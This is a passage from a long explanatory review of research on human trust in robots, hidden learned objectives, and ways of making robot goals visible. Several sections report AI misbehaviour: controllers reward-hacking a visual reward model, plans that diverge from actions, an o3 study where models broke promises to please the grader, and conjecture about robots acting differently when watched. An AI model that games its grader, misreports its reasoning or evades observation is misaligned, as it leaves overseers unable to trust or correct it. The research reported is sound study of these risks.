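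Other people may account for some of that gap. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) cites simulations in which people often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. Wagner warns researchers not to assume laboratory results will hold in a real emergency.

### Letting a robot through a locked door

In March 2016, Booth and colleagues placed a small wheeled robot at the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories and had it ask passers-by for help. A hidden operator steered it, chose its phrases and received live sound and video from it. Signs at the doors discouraged residents from letting strangers follow them in, and less than a week earlier students had received an email warning about thieves who got in that way. In some trials the robot carried a box of cookies and bore the branding of Robot Grub, a fictional delivery company.

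| The robot's request | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asks to leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot asks to enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Cookie robot asks to enter | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

Booth and colleagues conclude that individuals were as likely to let the plain robot in as out, because the difference was not statistically significant. But an experiment with 26 people could easily have missed a real difference. The effect of the cookies is much clearer. People who met the plain robot at the entrance said they "couldn't determine the robot's intention". Almost everyone who met the cookie robot thought it was delivering cookies, so the disguise worked by giving people an innocent goal to infer.

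Groups let the robot in at similar rates with or without the disguise. A member of one group asked the undisguised robot whether it had "swipe", meaning a card that opens the door. The robot only repeated its request, and the group let it in.

In 15 of the 72 trials, somebody mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it anyway. People who did not mention a bomb helped about half the time. Booth and colleagues suggest that the students assumed somebody else would deal with the danger. The interview questions may also have contributed to the pattern. The researchers asked helpers about their concerns but asked refusers why they had refused, so helpers who were worried about a bomb were more directly prompted to say so than refusers were.

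These cases also fit poorly with the study's definition of overtrust, which is the belief that a robot will not deceive people or put them at risk. A student who thinks a robot may be a bomb does not believe this, even if she opens the door. She may open it because she is curious or does not want to seem rude. One participant admitted that she let the robot in only to share the video on Snapchat.

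Suspicion may also fail to protect people who receive medical advice. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), an online study, a family healthcare robot contradicted what a person remembered. Many participants were likely to follow the robot even when they suspected a malfunction or third-party interference.

People let other people through secure doors too. Booth and colleagues cite a US aviation report in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. The dormitory results therefore don't show that people trust robots more than human strangers. Testing that would require a human courier at the same doors.

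The library experiment by Washburn and colleagues is the closest later test. Students followed a delivery robot to three places and left a package at each. On one route, the robot stopped at a door marked as an emergency exit with an alarm. Nobody opened the door, even when the robot waited for a minute or nudged it. However, the robot never asked in words, and several students were unsure what it wanted. All three people who saw the robot nudge the door thought it was malfunctioning. The result is therefore weak evidence of how students would have responded to a clear request.

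Groups were bolder than individuals, as at Harvard. When the packages had no labels, both pairs of friends entered a common room that might have been private, but only two of the 11 individuals did. These numbers are too small to establish the difference on their own.

### Winning trust before using it

Social engineering means manipulating people into giving up information, access or money. *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction* (Aroyo, Rea and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment based on former hacker Kevin Mitnick's model of such attacks. The humanoid robot iCub first chatted with participants and asked them private questions. It then helped them look for five hidden eggs, with a prize of €7.50 for finding them all within 20 minutes. Its hints were always reliable. iCub then told anyone who succeeded that they could look for a sixth egg, doubling their prize if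 they found it but losing it all if they failed.

Participants tended to disclose sensitive information and follow the robot's suggestions, and everyone who found the five eggs took the gamble. In *Expectations Vs. Reality*, Aroyo, Pasquali and colleagues (2021) later ran the game with a robot that visibly malfunctioned. iCub's speech became distorted, its arm stopped halfway through pointing, and at one point it slumped forward and appeared to restart. Of the 63 people analysed, 15 found all five eggs. All 15 gambled, and seven won.

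At those odds, the gamble paid €7 on average, compared with €7.50 for keeping the prize, so accepting it was hardly reckless. These were also the players whose search had gone best. Offering the same gamble on a printed card would show how much iCub added to players' willingness to accept it. The disclosure is more worrying because the robot obtained private information before it had given anyone a useful hint.

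Aroyo and colleagues concluded that the faults did not significantly reduce trust. Only 22 of the 63 people noticed all four faults. The hints stayed correct throughout, and a screen showed the text when the speech failed, so anyone who kept following them was relying on the part of the system that still worked. Players did ask for fewer hints when the robot explained each fault (9.7 on average, against 12.3 without explanations).

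A doctoral thesis from the same line of work, *Bringing Human Robot Interaction towards Trust and Social Engineering*, describes a more troubling experiment in which a very human-like robot used its authority to pressure people into socially inappropriate acts. Most participants recognised that the requests were wrong but eventually obeyed, and they held the robot morally responsible.

### Children and groups of robots

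Solomon Asch's conformity experiments found that people will sometimes agree with a unanimous group even when they believe the group is wrong. Researchers have since run similar experiments with robots as the group. Children under ten tend to conform to robots, while adults have resisted in many studies, according to a summary of this research in *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, a study of students who heard a robot give an incorrect solution to a maths problem.

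The evidence on whether adults conform to robots is mixed. *Virtual agents and risk-taking behavior in adolescence* contrasts an experiment by Brandstetter and colleagues, which found no conformity to a group of robots, with others that found conformity in both adults and children.

People can conform because they think others know better (informational influence) or because they want others to accept them (normative influence). *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* cites work that separated the two and found that normative influence was more common towards humans than towards computers or robots, while informational influence was about equally common towards all three. An adult who goes along with a robot is therefore probably trusting its competence. The comparison doesn't establish that the same is true of young children, who might want a robot to like them.

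The distinction matters for safety. If a child follows a robot because she thinks it knows the answer, she may stop when a parent explains that it makes mistakes. But if she follows it because she wants to belong, she may keep copying it even when she knows it is wrong.

Children do not copy everything a robot does, though. In *Who will you imitate?*, schoolchildren played a movement game with a small Nao robot that sometimes performed odd actions. Most said afterwards that they had imitated it, but the videos showed less imitation than the children reported. The researchers suspect that the children gave the answer they thought was right. A study that relied on children's own accounts could overestimate a robot's influence on them.

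### Expressive robots and their mistakes

If a robot's face and gestures encourage people to treat it as a social partner, its mistakes may look like bad behaviour. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) tested this in an experiment reported in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, published in Science Robotics. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with a Pepper robot controlled by a hidden operator. Pepper spoke the same script to everyone, but it gestured, nodded and made eye contact with half of the men and stayed still with the others.

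Each man had three sessions with the robot, Pepper. The men chatted with it, then chose the most useful item for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for a different one. They also ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's critique and could change their ranking. In the first two sessions, Pepper's reasoning was sound. In the third, it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and defended its choices illogically.

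The researchers recorded how often the men changed their decisions to match Pepper's advice, and asked them about trust. A sensor on the forehead used near-infrared light to track blood oxygen in the front of the brain. The researchers also measured oxytocin, a hormone associated with bonding, in saliva samples.

Once Pepper began making errors, its influence fell by more than half, and people reported much less trust in both versions of the robot. With the expressive version, activity also rose in brain regions involved in reasoning about other minds. Men whose oxytocin was higher while it made errors trusted it less and took its advice less often. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, interpret this as a sign of suspicion.

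The public accounts disagree about how much the robot's expressiveness added to the loss of trust. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust declined "faster and more dramatically" with the expressive robot. Drexel's account reports that trust fell with both versions, which differed in how trust was linked to behaviour. For the expressive robot alone, the researchers found a chain from brain activity through oxytocin and lower trust to reduced influence, and they call that analysis exploratory.

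The errors always came in the last session, after the men had been talking to a robot for a long time, so boredom could also have contributed to the fall. Topoglu and colleagues checked the pattern with the order varied and found a small effect in the same direction. The brain signal alone is also hard to interpret as suspicion. In related experiments reported in *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions*, Topoglu (2026) found that activity in the same general area rose during mental teamwork when the robot performed well.

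**Does expression raise trust?** Expression clearly raised engagement in the Drexel study. The subtitle of *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) claims that people will trust a robot that pays attention to them even if it is wrong. In the library study, people were more inclined to think the robot wanted what was best for them when it spoke than when it only beeped (4.25 out of 5 versus 3.41). They did not trust the speaking robot significantly more overall, and only eight people rated it.

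The evidence on obedience is weaker still. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews several experiments in which varying how human-like a robot was had no significant effect on compliance. In another experiment, people obeyed a robot security guard more often if they perceived it as more human-like. Expression can therefore make a robot more engaging and perhaps make its motives seem better, but studies have not established that it increases trust in general. Some evidence suggests that it makes trust more fragile, based mostly on how people's reactions were linked rather than on how far their trust fell.

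The fall in trust was good for users' safety, because Pepper had started giving bad reasons and the men took its advice less often. The volunteers in the smoke-filled hallway did not adjust, perhaps because they had seen the robot fail only at a different, earlier task. iCub's players likewise saw a faulty body but received correct hints. In all three experiments, people seem to have responded more to visible errors in the advice than to other signs that the robot was unreliable. That would leave them vulnerable to a robot whose advice sounds reasonable but serves someone else's interests.

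### Trust in the robot or in the experimenter

A volunteer who follows a robot through smoke may be trusting the university not to hurt her, a possibility Robinette's team considered. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists some of the team's other explanations: the volunteers may have known they were in no real danger, followed the robot to be polite, or thought they had to follow it to finish the experiment.

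Washburn and colleagues add that agreeing to one request makes people more likely to agree to the next. In a classic experiment they cite, housewives who had answered a telephone survey were twice as likely to let a team of men into their homes to list their household products. Joining a robot study could have a similar effect. In an experiment by Salem and colleagues, 27 of 40 people poured orange juice on a plant because a robot asked them to, whether or not the robot had malfunctioned. Nobody gave the robot's authority as a reason.

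This objection mostly does not apply to the dormitory experiment. Its participants had no contact with the researchers until after they had met the robot, so they could not have been trying to please an experimenter. They may still have relied on Harvard's guards and staff to keep them safe. As another precaution, the researchers in *A Matter of Height* (2025) told participants that the experiment was over, and a robot then came in and invited them to fill out a 300-question survey. However, the participants were still waiting in the laboratory for their credits.

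Trust in the experimenter also cannot explain why behaviour changed with the robot's performance. The same university ran Pepper's good and bad sessions, but Pepper lost more than half its influence when it performed badly. The objection applies most strongly to the evacuation figures, because every volunteer knew that researchers had brought them there. Those figures probably overstate how many people would follow a robot in a real fire.

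Outside the laboratory, a patient may follow a hospital robot because she trusts the hospital, much as a volunteer in an experiment trusts the university. Her trust is misplaced if the hospital has not checked the robot's advice, or if a stranger has taken control of the machine. It would therefore be a mistake to dismiss this kind of obedience as an artefact of the experiment. But it calls for a different remedy, because persuading her that robots are fallible may do little if she assumes the hospital has already dealt with their faults.

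### Known injuries and losses

There are few documented cases of people being injured or losing money because they misread a social robot's intentions. The fatal example that Washburn and colleagues give is a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was watching television on a phone. The driver relied too heavily on the car's competence, but nothing in the account suggests that anyone mistook its goal.

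The most relevant harms are the loss of privacy, as with the Roomba pictures, and of peace of mind. People with dementia became distressed when they could not satisfy a meowing robot cat. This is a recorded harm from misreading a robot's goal, though it is mild compared with the dangers critics have in mind.

Such a short list is weak evidence that the danger is small. Few humanoids have reached homes, and most home robots are too light to do much damage. Washburn and colleagues suspect that overtrust may be more common with small domestic robots because they can do so little damage. The same mistaken belief about a heavier robot with arms could lead to much more serious harm.

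This kind of harm is also hard to identify afterwards. Accident investigators can describe where a robot's arm went, but only the injured person can say where she expected it to go. Someone who confided in a companion robot and later fell for a fraud might never connect the two.

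## When a learned objective is hidden from everyone

An investigator who wants to know what a robot was trying to do when it hurt someone would probably start by asking its maker. If the robot runs a script, the maker can find the rule that caused the movement. But if a trained network controls the robot, the maker can hand over the reward function, the training data and all the network's weights, and may still be unable to say what goal the robot was pursuing.

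### Why the maker may not know

Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well or resembles the demonstrations, regardless of what produces it inside the network. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a well-known video game example in which developers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right instead. As long as running right led to the coin, the agent did what the developers wanted, and its score gave them no reason to investigate.

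Robot controllers can have the same problem. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tested vision-language-action models on simulated household tasks, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers removed the bottle, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed on nothing. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm made nearly the same movements and still put the dressing in the basket. The robot had apparently memorised a movement for that scene, but an engineer who had seen only the normal trials would have concluded that it followed instructions. Similarly, in *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), all the models tested did poorly when given a new instruction in a familiar scene, and they tended to carry out a task they had learned well in training.

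The maker could try looking inside the network with a probe, a simple classifier that researchers use to read information from a network's internal activity. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes robot controllers in which a probe can identify the object named in the current instruction, although the robot goes for a different object. An engineer who found the right target inside such a controller would therefore be wrong to conclude that the robot was steering towards it. Sinha and colleagues say this kind of research on robot models is still at an early stage.

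### Rewarded for looking right

Robot developers increasingly train controllers with visual reward models, which take camera images and an instruction and score how well the robot has carried it out. This saves developers from writing a reward by hand, but the score depends on how the result looks, so training rewards a controller for seeming helpful. According to *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), general vision-language models used as scorers often detect success too early, and these false positives can lead a controller away from the intended task.

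*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot arm trained in this way to open the middle drawer of a unit whose upper drawer was already partly open. Before the training, the arm opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of simulated trials, and in 14.1% it failed but pulled the upper drawer further out. The researchers then trained the arm's controller against Robometer, a reward model that takes eight images of each attempt and returns a probability of success. For comparison, they trained other copies of the controller on the simulator's record of how far the middle drawer had opened.

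In simulation, training against Robometer raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record raised successes by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. The researchers then ran the controllers on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

| Controller on the physical arm | Opened the middle drawer | Opened the upper drawer instead |
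|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained against Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained controllers differed by 14.2 points in wrong-drawer failures (95% interval about 4 to 25), so the size of the effect on the real arm is uncertain, but its direction is fairly clear.

Robometer did not, on the whole, prefer the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues explain the result with an idealised formula for training that penalises a controller for moving too far from its original behaviour:

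new share of an outcome ∝ old share × exp(score / k)

Here k sets how strongly the penalty holds the controller back. Suppose that k = 1 and Robometer gives 0.8 to a success, 0.75 to a wrong-drawer failure and 0.2 to any other failure, such as fumbling at the handle. The exponentials of these scores are about 2.2, 2.1 and 1.2. If the old shares are 17%, 14% and 69%, multiplying each by its exponential and rescaling gives new shares of about 25%, 20% and 55%. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both become more common because both score far above the other failures, and the slightly higher score for success makes little difference.

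Developers usually check that the reward model can tell successes from failures and that the robot succeeds more often as training continues. This training passed both checks. Robometer scored a randomly chosen successful attempt above a randomly chosen failed one about 85% of the time, but most of the failures were fumbles. When the robot had failed by opening the wrong drawer, the figure was about 54%, barely better than chance.

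If asked, the developers would have said that their robot was trying to open the middle drawer. But "open a drawer" or "do what Robometer scores highly" would have described its behaviour at least as well. The experiment can't show which of these goals the controller had learned, if it had learned one at all. In about 58% of the physical trials, the robot opened neither drawer far enough to count.

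This error can be predicted and repaired. In a second task, stacking cubes, Luo and colleagues used the untrained controller's attempts to predict which of three arrangements would cause training to increase stacking of the wrong cube. Stacks of the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two. They also redrew the images before scoring to show every object the instruction didn't name in its original place, so that opening the upper drawer no longer looked like progress. On the physical arm, this reduced wrong-drawer failures to 10.8%. But the repair only addresses confusion between objects, and a developer has to suspect that confusion before using it.

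### When a person gives the score

Human evaluators make mistakes of this kind too. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. They sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it, and their approval trained the hand to stay there. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use this case to introduce a mathematical model of how an evaluator's false beliefs affect training.

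They assume that a person judges behaviour by its features, such as whether the robot grasped the ball. Each feature ω has a value R(ω) to the person. If λ(ω) is how far the feature is present in what the robot did, the true value of the behaviour is

G = Σ λ(ω) R(ω),

where the sum runs over all the features. The evaluator does not know λ. She sees a video, say, and forms a belief ε(ω) about how far each feature is present. Her feedback is therefore

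F = Σ ε(ω) R(ω).

For the robot hand, let "ball grasped" be worth 1 and "hand in front of the ball" be worth 0. The hand is in front of the ball without holding it, so G = 0. The evaluator believes that the hand has grasped the ball, so F = 1. Ordinary training assigns this 1 to what the hand actually did, so the hand learns to repeat it. The evaluator's feedback accurately reflects what she wants, but it is based on a false belief about what happened.

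Lang and Forré propose treating the feedback as a judgement of the behaviour the evaluator believed she had seen. If the developers know that she thought the hand was holding the ball, they can infer from her approval that she values grasping, and reward grasping from then on. Unlike Luo and colleagues' repair, which changes what the scorer sees, this method changes only how the developers interpret the evaluator's answer.

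Even perfect knowledge of an evaluator's beliefs may not be enough to infer what she values from her feedback. For example, an evaluator of a laundry robot might assume that every folded towel is also clean. Whenever she believes a towel is folded, she believes to the same degree that it is clean, so her feedback reveals only the sum of the two features' values. If the sum is 3, folding could be worth 3 and cleanliness nothing, or folding could be worth 1 and cleanliness 2. These possibilities call for different behaviour when the robot finds a dirty towel. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears in some cases, including when the evaluator's beliefs across everything she observes vary enough to cover all the combinations of features that can really occur.

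They accept that nobody can write down a real person's features and beliefs exactly, but show that a broader model can sometimes stand in for the true one. They suggest building it from the internal representations of a large pretrained model. The work is theoretical, and they did not test the method on evaluators or robots. But it shows that hiring more evaluators would not help if they all watched from the same misleading camera angle.

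### When the stated plan and the action disagree

Some vision-language-action models write out a plan before they move. If the plan reflected how the model chose its actions, a maker could learn the robot's objective by reading it. In September 2026, Sinha and colleagues described three ways a general-purpose robot can go wrong even when its user means no harm. It can make an objectionable plan, such as one to cut a building's power outside scheduled maintenance. It can make a sensible plan but carry it out badly, for example by gripping a bag of crisps so hard that it crushes them. Or its plan and action can disagree, which includes doing the right thing for reasons other than the stated ones.

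A mismatch between a robot's written plan and its actions is the most serious of these for anyone trying to learn the robot's goal, because the plan is then evidence for the wrong goal. Sinha and colleagues discuss imagined robots and give no measurements, but other researchers have measured the mismatch in existing models.

In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to alternate between writing a short plan and moving a simulated arm. On the familiar tasks in their smallest dataset, the written plans were always correct, and most failures happened because the arm did not carry them out. In one example, the plan was to pick up a tin of soup, but the arm took the cream cheese. They then had the model generate ten possible movements for each plan, simulated the results and used a vision-language model to choose one that matched the plan. This raised success on familiar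 tasks by 8%. When they changed the background and the camera's viewpoint, this method succeeded 45% of the time, more than 17% above the next best method.

These gains do not measure how often the robot pursued a goal other than the one in its plan. Choosing among ten attempts would also help a robot that was aiming for the soup but was clumsy. Wu and colleagues say that the actions may be imprecise or may serve a different subgoal, and both count as failures in the success rate. They also suspect that the mismatch becomes more likely as a model learns more skills, because it then has more ways to move that don't fit the plan.

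In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves a robot's performance from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the robot chose its action. They compared a driving model before and after reinforcement learning aimed at better driving, using 200 recorded scenes. An annotator judged whether each version's written reasoning fitted the scene. The later version often predicted a better path even when its reasoning had not improved or had got worse. Foutter and colleagues call the link between the quality of the reasoning and the quality of the path inconclusive, which is fair given that they used one annotator and one family of models.

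To find out whether an explanation is faithful, a researcher has to change what the explanation cites and see whether the action changes too. If a car's explanation for changing lanes is that a fallen tree blocks the road, the car should stay in its lane when the researcher edits the tree out of the image. Checking that the explanation is consistent is not enough because, as Foutter and colleagues point out, a model could write a consistent explanation while computing its action some other way.

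In one model, the written reasoning did steer the arm. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, gave the model instructions that named the wrong object, then replaced its reasoning with what it would have written for the correct instruction. This recovered more than half of the success lost to the wrong instructions. Anyone able to alter the text can therefore also redirect the robot. They cite an earlier test of another model, which nearly always did what its reasoning described and never what the mismatched instruction asked for. How far a robot's stated plan can be trusted thus varies from model to model, and a buyer cannot tell which kind she has. All of these results come from simulation or recorded driving, and none involved a person listening to a robot explain itself.

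### Evidence from language models

A model can earn a high score by aiming at what its developers want or by aiming at whatever its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two look the same from outside. Højmark and colleagues call the second case reward-seeking, but only if the model represents its grader and acts on its estimate of what the grader rewards.

Højmark and colleagues looked for reward-seeking in language models without bodies. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from an early and a late stage of one training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version further on invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit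 promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Both versions leaned towards the grader, and the gap grew from 16 points in the early version to 78 in the late one. A model that followed the leadership would have leaned the other way. The late version could look very honest, but mostly when the documents had led it to expect that honesty would score well. Neither version was a finished product, and how further training affects honesty or safety is a separate question. Models also sometimes recognise such an experiment as a test, which makes the results harder to interpret.

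Language model developers have put far more work into detecting such problems than anyone has reported for home robots. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. It bases this on experience with earlier models, studies of models deliberately trained to be misaligned, a review of the actual training, and tests of the finished models. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

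Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the evaluation group METR, assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and drew only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing.

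Applying any of this to robots requires an inference. Experiments on robot controllers have shown that training can produce the wrong behaviour while the developers' checks pass, and that written plans can differ from actions, but they have not shown a robot controller modelling its grader. The controller in the drawer experiment had about 250 million adjustable numbers and turned images into arm movements, so there is little reason to think it represented Robometer at all. The inference is more plausible for robots that use a large language model to plan or talk, especially if their makers train them further on customers' approval. Sinha and colleagues also conjecture that a future robot might behave differently when people are watching, or rearrange a room so that people see less.

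### From a hidden objective to an injury

The argument that hidden objectives put users in physical danger has four premises:

1. Users predict what a robot will do, and decide when to correct it, from their beliefs about its goal.
2. The robot's ordinary behaviour fits several goals.
3. A human-like body and voice lead users to settle on the most familiar of these goals.
4. The goals call for different behaviour in unusual situations, and in some of those a robot can injure someone.

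If all four are true, a user's predictions are most likely to fail when she most needs them. She may also step in too late, because until that moment the robot will have done what she expected.

Users don't always rely on beliefs about a robot's goals. An owner who has seen her robot stop at the edge of the rug fifty times expects it to stop there again, whatever she thinks its goal is. She can also press a stop button without any belief about its goal. But she has to decide when to press it, and research on the timing of corrections suggests that people step in when a movement departs from what they think the goal requires. Habit is also least useful in situations the owner has never seen. Those are the cases this argument is about, so the premise that users rely on beliefs about goals is most secure there.

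The premise that ordinary behaviour fits several goals has the best support. It follows from the mathematics of inferring goals from behaviour, and the robot experiments provide examples. The arm that put the salad dressing in the basket seemed to be following instructions until someone gave it a meaningless one.

The evidence is weakest for the premise that a human-like form makes people more likely to assume a familiar goal. Human-like looks and behaviour make people more inclined to explain a robot in mental terms, but the studies did not measure which goal people then chose. A direct test would show people the same ambiguous movement performed by a humanoid and by a plain arm, and ask what each was trying to do. The argument does not depend on this premise, however. An owner who bought a box on wheels because an advertisement called it a helper may also assume that it is trying to help.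 If the premise is false, the danger still exists, but in this respect it is no greater for humanoids than for other robots.

Robots do learn goals that differ from the intended ones. The simulated robots went back to familiar tasks when given new instructions, and the arm in the drawer experiment went wrong in an ordinary scene. Most of these errors would be harmless in a kitchen, such as fetching cream cheese instead of soup. Whether an error could injure someone depends on what the training leaves out. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that two situations can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in something needed to choose a safe action. For example, a robot rewarded only for clearing the table may treat a mug of boiling tea the same as a mug of cold tea, even though the boiling tea could scald a toddler standing by the table.

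Many engineers would answer that users don't need to know a robot's objective if the robot cannot hurt them. A separate controller can limit the robot's speed and force, keep it away from people, and stop it when it touches something unexpected. Engineers define a set of unsafe physical states, such as a collision above a certain force, and can often prove that the robot will avoid them if their assumptions about its body and surroundings hold. The proof does not depend on the robot's objective. This is a good answer for blows and crushing injuries, and a strong reason to fit such limits whatever one thinks of the rest of the argument.

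A robot can cause harm without using dangerous force. Sinha and colleagues give the examples of a robot that hands an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, serves peanuts to someone with an allergy, leaves a blanket on a heater or mixes bleach with ammonia while cleaning. It could do each of these slowly and gently. Makers can forbid particular actions, but Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every dangerous combination of objects and circumstances. A rule also works only if the robot recognises when it applies, so a ban on putting cloth on heaters won't help if the robot mistakes a heater for a shelf.

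Physical limits also interfere with some of the jobs people most want robots to do. A robot that lifts an elderly man out of bed has to be strong enough to hurt him. A force limit low enough to keep him safe whatever the robot's objective would also make the robot too weak to lift him.

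## Ways of making a robot's goals visible

Force limits cannot fully protect people from a robot that needs strength for its job, so the people around it also need to know what it is about to do and why. Designers have tried to convey this through movement, screens, speech and written notices. Most of these methods correct only one kind of false belief. For example, few would help an owner who undresses in front of a robot because it has turned its head away, unaware that its chest camera is still running.

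### Showing the next movement

Legible motion corrects false beliefs about where a robot is heading or, in a corridor, which side it will pass on. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, 45 people walked up and down a hallway, putting coloured stickers on a pad at each end, while a robot travelled the other way. They moved more smoothly when the robot's path showed which side it would pass on than when it showed its destination, especially if the robot could change its choice of side. They also found the robot more competent and less demanding to deal with.

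The robot's planner uses a model of the pedestrian that allows for distraction. She gives each possible intention g a probability

P(g | path) ∝ exp(−C(path, g) / λ)

where C is the cost of the robot's path if g were its intention, and λ is her inattention. Suppose C is 1 for passing on the left and 3 for passing on the right. An attentive pedestrian with λ = 1 gives the left a probability of about 0.88. If she is texting and λ is 10, she gives it 0.55, little better than a coin toss. In a second experiment, also with 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted people walk smoothly, although their ratings of the robot did not consistently reflect this.

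A robot can also announce its movements. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people short online videos of Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, and asked them what it would do next.

| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body movement, such as leaning | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Speech | 82% |
| Text on the robot | 88% |

Participants chose from six answers, so 14% is about what guessing would give. The spoken and written signals stated the next action, such as "turning left", and the researchers enlarged the robot's display in the videos. The high scores therefore mainly show that people noticed and believed the words, and they would probably have believed a false announcement too. Conflicting signals in some videos, such as text indicating a right turn while the body twisted left, lowered trust only slightly.

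Better signals of this kind could help people avoid a moving arm, but they don't explain what the movement is for. They also wouldn't correct the owner's mistake, because the averted head is already a clear movement and the mistake is about a camera that does not move.

### Showing the robot's priorities

To correct false beliefs about a robot's purpose, a designer can display what its program is doing as it runs. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) ran an early test of this in *Improving Robot Transparency*, using R5, a small tracked robot that searches for people. Its program has six "drives", or possible goals, including detecting humans, avoiding obstacles and protecting its motors. Sensor readings trigger a drive, which can interrupt any drive of lower priority. A screen listed the drives and highlighted whichever was active.

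In an online experiment, 22 people watched a video of the robot alone and 23 watched it with the display. Another 55 saw the robot at a science centre in Bristol, 27 of them with the screen switched on. A researcher who did not know which group people were in then scored their descriptions of what the robot was doing. With the display, the average score rose from 1.86 to 3.39 out of 6 online, and from 1.89 to 3.52 in person. (The paper gives the same scale for both, though it scored an extra question in person, which should have raised the maximum to 8.)

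The display raised people's confidence as well. At the science centre, the share who said they understood the robot's objective rose from 50% to 89%, although their descriptions were still only about half right. One viewer with a science or engineering degree thought R5 was mapping the area and might be about to throw something into a bucket. The labels on the screen also revealed part of the answer, because one of them was the drive to detect humans.

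A robot can also reveal its goals without a screen. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers (2017) had a robot speak its choices of behaviour aloud, which improved understanding about as much as the display had. In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues (2019) used a phone app to show R5's priorities beside the robot in the camera's view. People who used the app rated R5 as more alive (3.27 against 2.39 out of 5) and were more willing to trust a robot like it in their homes, though only 20 people in each group answered the trust question. The app receives a record of the robot's activity over Wi-Fi, but it doesn't show what else a home robot might transmit. The extra trust may have been reasonable for R5's behaviour, but the app gave people no basis for trusting how a robot handles their data.

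A designer cannot assume that a feature will have the intended effect. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) presents a questionnaire on how transparent people find a robot's behaviour. Changes to the robot's transparency affected trust and acceptance, but making the robot more predictable also changed other aspects of how transparent it seemed.

The larger problem is that a display shows only what programmers have connected to it. If a separate program records from the chest camera, the owner's screen might show "give privacy" but not the recording. A trained network also has no list of drives to display.

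### Explanations in words

An owner could ask a robot why it turned its head. A true answer would correct a false belief about the robot's reasons, but the robot could also give a false answer. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) describes a hypothetical robot that breaks a cup, buys a new one and explains that the old cup was dirty, or that it is the owner's birthday. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) notes that well-meant explanations can also come close to lying. An explanation constructed afterwards may describe reasoning the software never used, and an explanation may be brief because it relies on a false belief the user already holds.

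Experiments with text instead of robots suggest how well people can judge explanations. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates science and maths problems that were too hard for most of them, along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Five groups of 25 people each saw a different kind of explanation. The last column below is derived from the accuracy figures in the paper.

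| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their figures support this only weakly. These two kinds of explanation raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and of wrong ones by only two to five, a difference that could easily be chance in groups this small. The evidence for giving both sides is somewhat stronger, because only people shown both sides were clearly less willing to accept wrong answers than people who saw no explanation.

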